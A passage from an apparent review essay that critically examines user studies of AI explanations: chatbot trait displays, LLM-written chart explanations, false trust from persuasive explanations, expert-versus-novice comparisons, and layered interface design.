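Karny and colleagues checked the scores using instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, but only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. These results show how well the scores reflect the instructions, but the chatbot may behave differently in a long conversation.

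### More trust, but no more confidence in prediction

Eighty people then designed a chatbot for emotional support and had ten minutes to talk to it and revise it. Forty-two saw the sunburst, and 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Afterwards, the sunburst group reported more trust in their chatbot, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group (p = 0.042, d = 0.46).

The sunburst group's higher final trust rating is weak evidence that the sunburst increased trust. That group had already reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The final trust rating was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers.

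The sunburst group was no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. They did not revise their instructions significantly more often, and their finished chatbots had similar scores. The group still rated the diagram 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. One participant asked for honesty, saw little weight on it in the diagram, and then received false information from the chatbot. The diagram gave a useful warning in that case, but the experiment did not test whether it generally helped people predict what their chatbots would do.

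Karny and colleagues argue that people need such help because participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits before seeing the diagram. They tended to expect too much honesty and empathy and too little sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But the researchers compared these guesses with the persona scores, not with the chatbots' behaviour, so some guesses counted as wrong may have been right.

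### Putting charts into words

Language models can also describe charts that people find hard to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol seven explanation charts, including LIME and SHAP charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The model wrote a short text for each one, explaining how to read it, what it showed in this case and why that mattered.

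The 128 participants rated every chart twice, once with the text and once without, and half saw the versions with text first. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust by 0.26 points, from 3.76 to 4.01 (the averages are rounded). Dividing the average change by the spread of individual changes gives effect sizes of 0.47 for understanding and 0.39 for trust. The changes varied a lot between participants, and about a quarter reported less understanding with the text.

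People who see both versions may guess that the one with more explanation is supposed to be better. The first seven ratings avoid this problem because nobody had yet seen the other version. In these ratings, perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the text, but trust was only 0.10 points higher (p = 0.40). This comparison is less precise, so it doesn't rule out an effect on trust, but the evidence for that effect comes mainly from people who could compare the two versions.

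The participants were not typical newcomers, since 59.4 per cent said they used explainable AI tools at least weekly. Fifty-three participants failed at least one attention check, but excluding them gave similar results.

### Why perceived understanding is not tested understanding

Truss and colleagues measured understanding by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works". No question had a right answer, so someone who mistook a LIME bar for a cause of heart attacks could still agree strongly. The statement is also about the model, whereas the text explains a chart, so a reader might learn that yellow marks an important region without learning how the model detects a fault.

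The time people spent on each page is another reason for caution. The text about the circuit board has roughly 190 words, but half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings. Few people can read that fast, yet this chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points. Just seeing a clear-looking text may have reassured some participants. In an earlier sample of 63 people, the text nearly doubled the median time per page and the gains were similar, so this explanation may not apply to everyone.

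The text about the circuit board also reported that heatmaps had helped inspectors find more defects, and two other texts included performance information too. When Truss and colleagues left out all three charts, the gains shrank only slightly, to 0.33 and 0.22 points. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text can create an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks and error-detection tasks for high-stakes uses.

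Other studies suggest that this illusion is a real risk. Among participants who saw the biased loan model, perceived and tested comprehension correlated at only 0.33. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after seeing explanations but predicted its decisions poorly. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites evidence that people can find an explanation easy to understand and still misinterpret it. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople found SHAP charts clearer with text tailored to the case, so higher ratings like these need to be supported by a test of understanding.

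In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked 68 people about a model's credit decisions, using SHAP plots for some questions and stories that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values for others. With a story, 83.8 per cent chose the right summary of the model's reasons, compared with 33.8 per cent with a plot. When asked what would happen if two features changed, 64.7 per cent answered correctly with a story and 48.5 per cent with a plot. The difference was not significant when participants had to match a statement to the explanation.

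The stories had an advantage on the first question because they often ended with a summary of their own. They could also be wrong. One described a loan applicant as living in "their own house", although his data listed him as a renter. Five data scientists in a related survey complained that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct. Readers who cannot check a story against the chart can miss such errors when the text is fluent.

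### When more trust does not improve decisions

Participants in the loan study judged a model that treated women unfairly. The researchers tested their comprehension, and the clearer displays revealed the unfairness, so lower trust was a reasonable response. In the chart study, the researchers did not vary the quality of the models or test comprehension, and the texts were not designed to reveal faults. The sunburst could reveal unwanted traits, but the researchers did not check whether people trusted well-behaved chatbots more than badly behaved ones. The results are therefore compatible. An explanation can lower trust by revealing a fault, and raise it by showing that a model is sound or by making the model seem familiar.

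To separate these effects, researchers need to know when the model is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict a person's income or whether a student would pass a course, with advice from a language model. Adding a written justification made people follow the advice more often but did not significantly change their accuracy. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong advice.

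Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 25 people in each condition difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy rates they report.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | about 53% |
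| Answer with arguments for it | 75% | about 58% |
| Answer with arguments for and against it | 68% | about 47% |

People who saw only arguments for an answer accepted more answers, both correct and wrong, than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, but fewer correct answers than the group that saw only arguments in favour. The groups were small and the texts justified answers instead of describing charts, but the same approach could suit a chart. For example, the text beside a heatmap could cover both what supports the prediction and what the heatmap cannot rule out.

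Higher trust is a poor aim when a model's quality is uncertain or varies from case to case, when users cannot check its output themselves, or when the designer benefits from acceptance, as a lender might if refused applicants stopped asking questions. A better measure is how much more people trust a good model than a bad one. Kaufman and colleagues found such a difference when they replaced the unfair model, but that experiment used only one display design. To find out whether clearer displays increase the difference, they would have to show both models in a less clear display too.

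Designers still have a reasonable case for seeking trust, because a user who rejects every output is never misled but also loses the benefit of a good model. In the study behind the circuit board example, inspectors found 93 per cent of defects with heatmaps and 82 per cent without them, so an inspector who ignored the heatmaps would probably miss more defects. Designers with evidence like this have good reason to encourage trust, and can do so by showing users the evidence.

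Karny and colleagues also argue that transparency supports informed consent, even if it gives people no more control. People may reasonably prefer a chatbot whose likely traits they can inspect before they confide in it. But consent is informed only if the display is accurate, and the sunburst's score for truthfulness comes from the hallucination measure, the least reliable of the eight.

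## Studies that show experts and non-experts the same explanation

Researchers have mostly studied experts through case studies and non-experts through quizzes and questionnaires, so the results are hard to compare. A few studies avoid this problem by giving both groups the same explanation and task. Their results seem to conflict on how much expertise matters, partly because some measured how well people performed and others asked what people liked or trusted.

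### Predicting what activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use pictures to predict what activates one unit of a network trained on photographs. Of the studies comparing experts with non-experts, this one comes closest to using a real deep learning visualisation.

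In each round, a participant saw one or nine pictures that strongly activated the unit, sometimes next to pictures that activated it very little. The pictures were either real photographs or synthetic feature visualisations. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that also strongly activated the unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

In a first experiment, ten experts chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. A second experiment compared ten experts with 13 lay people. The researchers expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with photographs, and this advantage did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.53).

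The second p-value matters more to a designer, who would have reason to give the two groups different displays only if each did better with a different type of picture. Borowski and colleagues found no sign of this.

However, a comparison of ten people with 13 can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. At 1.2, nearly nine in ten experts would outscore the average lay person. The comparison could easily have missed a smaller but useful advantage.

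The task also gave experts little chance to use what they know, because knowing how a kernel works hardly helps people spot what several pictures have in common. Participants learned the right answer after every round, and lay people said this helped them find new strategies. The result shows that people without training can use such pictures to predict a unit's response, but not that they could work out why a network fails or what to change.

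Experts and lay people saw the same pictures but received different instructions. The instructions for lay people described the "favorite images" of a "computer program" instead of images that maximally activate a feature map. Changing the wording this way takes a designer almost no effort, but no lay people received the technical version, so the experiment can't show whether the simpler wording was necessary.

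### Follow-up experiments

Members of the same team repeated the comparison between photographs and synthetic images with 260 people recruited online. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report that participants were right 84 per cent of the time with photographs and 65 per cent with synthetic images. The study confirmed the advantage of photographs but had no expert group. The researchers cited the similarity between experts and lay people in the earlier study as one reason for recruiting online.

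They also devised a harder task. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows which part of a picture causes the activation should be able to do this.

Online participants scored 60 per cent without example images, 67 per cent with synthetic ones, and about the same with photographs. A person who ignored the examples and chose the copy with more of the main object visible would have scored about 63 per cent.

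The only experts in this experiment were the paper's two first authors, who scored just 1 to 6 per cent better than the online participants. They had designed the task and saw the same images several times, advantages that ordinary experts would not have. Their small lead suggests that the pictures lack the necessary information, in which case more training would not help viewers much.

Two authors cannot represent experts in general, though. The online group was also more capable than a random sample of the public, because Zimmermann and colleagues kept only people who passed several checks. For participants shown example pictures, these checks included answering a whole block of practice questions correctly within five attempts.

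*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a similar covering task with 191 online participants. The study assigned them to different kinds of visualisation to find out which worked best, and did not compare levels of expertise. Even with these follow-ups, the comparison of experts and lay people is still based on the original 23 participants.

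### Three robots and some unlabelled numbers

Differences between the groups are easier to find when researchers ask for opinions. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet, where a robot had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch their food.

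Participants watched videos of three robots that took the same actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only stated its action, as in "I will stand still." The third displayed five unlabelled numbers.

These numbers were Q-values, the program's estimates of how much future reward each action would bring. The program always chose the action with the highest value. In one scene where the robot stood still, for example, the highest number was 2.07. Q-values show which action the program rates highest, but not how it arrived at that rating. The researchers did not tell any of the participants what the numbers meant.

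Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. The AI students preferred the robot that gave reasons on all five qualities. Friendliness was the only quality on which the other group clearly preferred it to the robot that stated its actions.

Over all five qualities, the students had about twice the other group's odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank, while the other group had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that stated its actions. These results are largely the same finding, because participants could not give tied ranks and both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons about equally. Ranking one of the remaining robots higher therefore generally meant ranking the other lower.

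The students thought the numerical robot was more intelligent than the one that stated its actions, even though they found it harder to understand. Many wrote that they could use the numbers to find faults. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," one wrote. A few worked out that each number stood for an action.

Some people without an AI background were impressed by the numerical robot (NR) for the opposite reason. One explained, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

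Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the students had more of it. The comments support the first claim well, but the second is less certain because rankings of the numerical robot's intelligence did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.178). The clearest difference was in understandability, where the students had almost nine times the odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. They had recently taken exams that covered this kind of program, so some of that difference may reflect real knowledge.

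The students were partly right to expect numbers to help with debugging. An engineer could use labelled Q-values to find which of a robot's actions had been valued wrongly. The students' mistake was to treat the numbers as a sign of intelligence before they knew what they measured, much as data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues trusted charts they had misread.

The reasons given in the explanation that people liked best came from a separate language model, which imitated what a person might say while taking the same actions. They were meant to sound plausible, but did not come from the calculation that chose the action. Participants never had to predict a robot's next move or decide when to rely on it, so the rankings don't show which explanation would have helped them most.

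The study also did not test a deep learning visualisation. The robots' decisions came from a table of learned values, not a deep network, and participants saw text and numbers but no charts. It is still relevant to expert tools that display raw activations or scores, because readers may take the presence of numbers as evidence that a model is sound.

### Satisfaction with a no-code tool

DashAI lets people train and examine models without programming. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts used it to explain a model that predicted which customers would leave a company.

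The explanations used three kinds of chart. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. A permutation importance chart shows how much worse the model performs when the values of one feature are shuffled. The third kind shows SHAP values for a single prediction.

The novices were more satisfied with these explanations, while the experts more often said they were incomplete or lacked detail. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The novices also reported more trust, but answers to the trust questionnaire were not very consistent, and the researchers advise caution.

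In Abarca and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw explanations and nobody rated the model without them. The experiment therefore cannot support the researchers' claim that explanations improved people's confidence in the model.

Success rates of 80 to 100 per cent on the explanation tasks are also weak evidence of understanding. Participants succeeded if they displayed the charts and interpreted them aloud, and the listed criteria did not require a correct interpretation. The rates are not broken down by expertise either.

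In the satisfaction questionnaire, the typical participant strongly agreed that the explanations showed how accurate the model was, but none of the three charts is designed to show how often a model is right. Novices who agreed may have been satisfied because they misunderstood the charts, so the experts may have had good reason to be critical.

The model was also much simpler than a neural network. It classified each customer by finding the most similar customers in its data. The charts would look the same for a deep network, but the experiment did not involve layers, activations or anything else specific to deep learning.

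### Tools with several parts

Experts and non-experts can also use different parts of the same display, as Zöller and colleagues (2023) observed in a study of 36 people who used *XAutoML*, an interface for examining automatically built models. This supports putting several views in one tool, but people do not always choose the view that would help them most.

In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, Szymanski and colleagues (2021) found that adding text to charts helped users understand them correctly, especially lay users, who needed more help. A designer could therefore give everyone the text without building a second display.

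Other comparisons are mainly useful for improving a tool. The *explAIner* study (Spinner and colleagues, 2019) observed nine people, from novices to model developers, which is enough to reveal design problems but too few to measure differences between groups. In *iVLAIR*, Kuppusami (2023) asked experts and non-experts to compare a visual classification tool with writing Python code. The study collected usability ratings and comments, which can show what people find easier but not whether they understand the model.

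### Which personal traits mattered

If a person's background affects how well they understand explanations, designers might adapt each display to its user. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) looked for traits that could guide this personalisation and found very few.

In one study, 149 participants checked whether a deep network had correctly labelled internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, a LIME bar chart showed the ten words that had most influenced the label. Participants could correct the label, change the weight of a word or add a word that the chart had missed. After up to 20 minutes, they answered 12 questions, worth 15 points in total, about how the system worked.

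The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared these with four outcomes: engagement, trust, how well people thought they understood the system, and how well they actually did.

Only age and openness had a clear link with any outcome. Older people and those more open to new ideas scored lower on actual understanding. A person 30 years older than another scored about two points lower on average. Some questions were about how to use the interface, so the difference may partly reflect familiarity with software.

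The result for openness is less convincing. Eight characteristics and four outcomes give 32 possible links, of which one or two would normally appear significant by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the link with age (p < 0.001), but a more plausible one for the link with openness (p = 0.026). The questionnaire also had only two questions for each personality trait, and Nimmo and colleagues say it does not measure openness robustly.

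Previous experience with AI did not predict any of the four outcomes, but the participants had little of it. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their experience at 3.15 on average, and none rated it above 6. The study suggests that small differences in experience among non-experts don't matter much, but it provides almost no evidence about professional developers.

It also used only one kind of explanation, so it could not show whether a different one would suit some people better.

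### The results side by side

The table covers the five studies with the most detailed results.

| Study | People | What they saw | What researchers measured | Effect of expertise | Similarity to deep learning visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | 10 experts, 13 lay people | Pictures that activate a unit | Correct predictions | No significant difference | Very close |
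| Zimmermann and colleagues, covering task | 2 authors, 50 online participants per display | Pictures that activate a unit | Correct predictions | Authors 1–6% better | Very close |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 96 AI students, 83 people without AI knowledge | Sentences or numbers from robots | Rankings and comments | Students ranked numbers higher and plain statements lower | Distant |
| Abarca and colleagues | 10 experts, 10 novices | Three charts of a simple model | Satisfaction and trust | Novices more positive, but not significantly more satisfied | Similar charts, different kind of model |
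| Nimmo and colleagues | 149 people, mostly with little AI experience | LIME charts of a deep network | Engagement, trust, and perceived and actual understanding | None found within a narrow range of experience | Close |

In these five studies, expertise made little difference to scores on tasks with right answers, but people's opinions of explanations seemed to vary with their background. Because the studies differed in their tasks, models and participants, the evidence is not strong enough to conclude that experts and non-experts understand displays equally well and differ only in their preferences.

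A fair comparison of the two groups requires a task that both can attempt. This rules out much of the work that requires expertise, such as diagnosing a failed training run from weights and activations. A study that included such work would probably find a large difference in performance, but most of that difference would come from what people knew before they saw the display.

Users' opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of how well they understand the system. In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, participants' perceived and actual understanding had a correlation of only 0.014, so people who felt they understood the system scored no better than those who didn't. The novices' greater satisfaction with DashAI is therefore weak evidence that its charts suit them. The experts' complaints may be more useful to a designer, because they point to missing information.

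Neither the robot study nor the DashAI study varied the quality of its system, so we also can't tell from the results which group trusted the system appropriately.

### Who counts as an expert

The studies use the word "expert" for people with very different knowledge. Borowski and colleagues accepted anyone familiar with convolutional networks, including some who had not heard of feature visualisations. Ehsan and colleagues chose students who passed a knowledge test, but avoid calling them experts. Abarca and colleagues do not say what qualified their experts.

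None of these groups clearly consists of engineers who build and repair models for a living. A student who has learned what a Q-value is may expect it to be useful, while an engineer who has spent months debugging similar programs may know when it is misleading. The students' faith in numbers could therefore disappear or grow stronger with practice, and the study cannot show which because everyone with an AI background was at about the same stage.

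Borowski and colleagues divided their experts by familiarity with feature visualisations, but found no consistent pattern. With synthetic images, the more experienced people did worse in one experiment and better in the other. Some of these subgroups contained only one person.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to careers in machine learning, so the groups differ in other ways. People who choose an AI course may already like numbers, in which case the course did not cause their preference. Ehsan and colleagues matched their groups by age and education, but the students came from one university, while the non-experts were paid online workers. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity with technology might explain some of the difference.

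Testing students before and after a course would help to separate these explanations. Their training would be a likely cause if they began to trust unlabelled numbers only after learning to work with them, but not if they already trusted such numbers on the first day.

### The case for and against tailoring

The strongest reason to tailor a display is that people use it for different purposes. Many of the AI students wanted information to help them find faults, while people without an AI background valued confirmation that a robot was doing what it said. A single sentence can provide that confirmation, but an engineer looking for a fault needs to see the values behind the decision.

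However, Suresh and colleagues argued that people's backgrounds only roughly indicate what they want to use an explanation for. A display that chose each person's version by their job would sometimes hide information they needed.

Personalisation also has practical drawbacks. Nimmo and colleagues point out that users might have to fill in a long questionnaire before seeing an explanation, which makes little sense for a system they will use once. A designer who knew that older people understood a chart less well would still not know what to change. The researchers still see room for some tailoring, and recommend studying large groups with different needs, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators, before trying to adapt displays to personality.

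Better wording, labels and examples may help everyone. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, both experts and non-experts did better with photographs and tended to do better with nine examples than with one. A designer could make these improvements without knowing anything about the user.

### One layered interface or separate tools

A layered interface is a compromise that lets users choose how much detail to see. Ehsan and colleagues suggest a form of progressive disclosure, in which the interface shows a reason in ordinary language and people can "unfold" the Q-values behind it.

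With layered explanations, designers don't have to decide in advance who is an expert. A radiologist could start with a plain statement about a scan and open the attribution map only if the statement seemed wrong. A domain expert who learned more about the model could open further layers without switching tools. Everyone would also start with the same account of the prediction, which might help a doctor and an engineer discuss an error.

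Layering an explanation controls when people see information, but it doesn't ensure that they interpret it correctly. People with an AI background are the most likely to open the Q-values, and many of them read too much into the numbers. Each layer therefore needs labels and a statement of what its contents can show. For the robots, the layer with the Q-values could name the action next to each value and explain that a higher value means the program predicts more reward, not that the prediction is correct.

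The layers also have to be consistent. If a language model writes a plausible reason unconnected to the calculation, showing the real values underneath will not correct it, and a non-expert who reads only the top layer will never see the conflict. The designer has to derive the written reason from the same evidence as the values, or say clearly that it is only an approximation.

Abarca and colleagues tested a related choice by having half their participants create and study three charts one at a time, while the other half worked with all three at once. Satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), but with ten people in each condition, the study was too small to show that the two approaches are equally good. Neither condition hid technical detail until someone asked for it.

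Separate tools make more sense when the groups need different models or different actions, as a student learning convolution and an engineer with a faulty network do. A single program for both would need features that a lesson never uses, and it might slow down the engineer's work. Someone contesting a loan decision also needs a different action, which a debugging tool can't provide just by adding another level of detail.

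A layered interface is more promising when users have a question about the same prediction and differ mainly in how much evidence they want. The radiologist and the engineer both need to know whether a model responded to a lesion or to something irrelevant in the scan. They could share a view of the scan and its attribution map, and the engineer could open further layers of the interface to examine activations.

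None of the five studies in the table compared a layered interface with separate tools. Researchers could make this comparison by randomly assigning experts and non-experts to either one layered interface or a tool made for their own group, then testing whether they could predict the model's behaviour and find planted faults. If both groups did as well with the layered interface as with their own tools, maintaining two tools would be hard to justify.

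If the benefit of a dedicated tool differed between the groups by half a standard deviation, such a test would need about 125 people in each of the four conditions, or 500 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual calculation. That includes about 250 experts, more than ten times as many as Borowski and colleagues recruited for either of their experiments. Researchers could manage with fewer people if each person tried both designs on different models, though what people learned from the first design might help them with the second.
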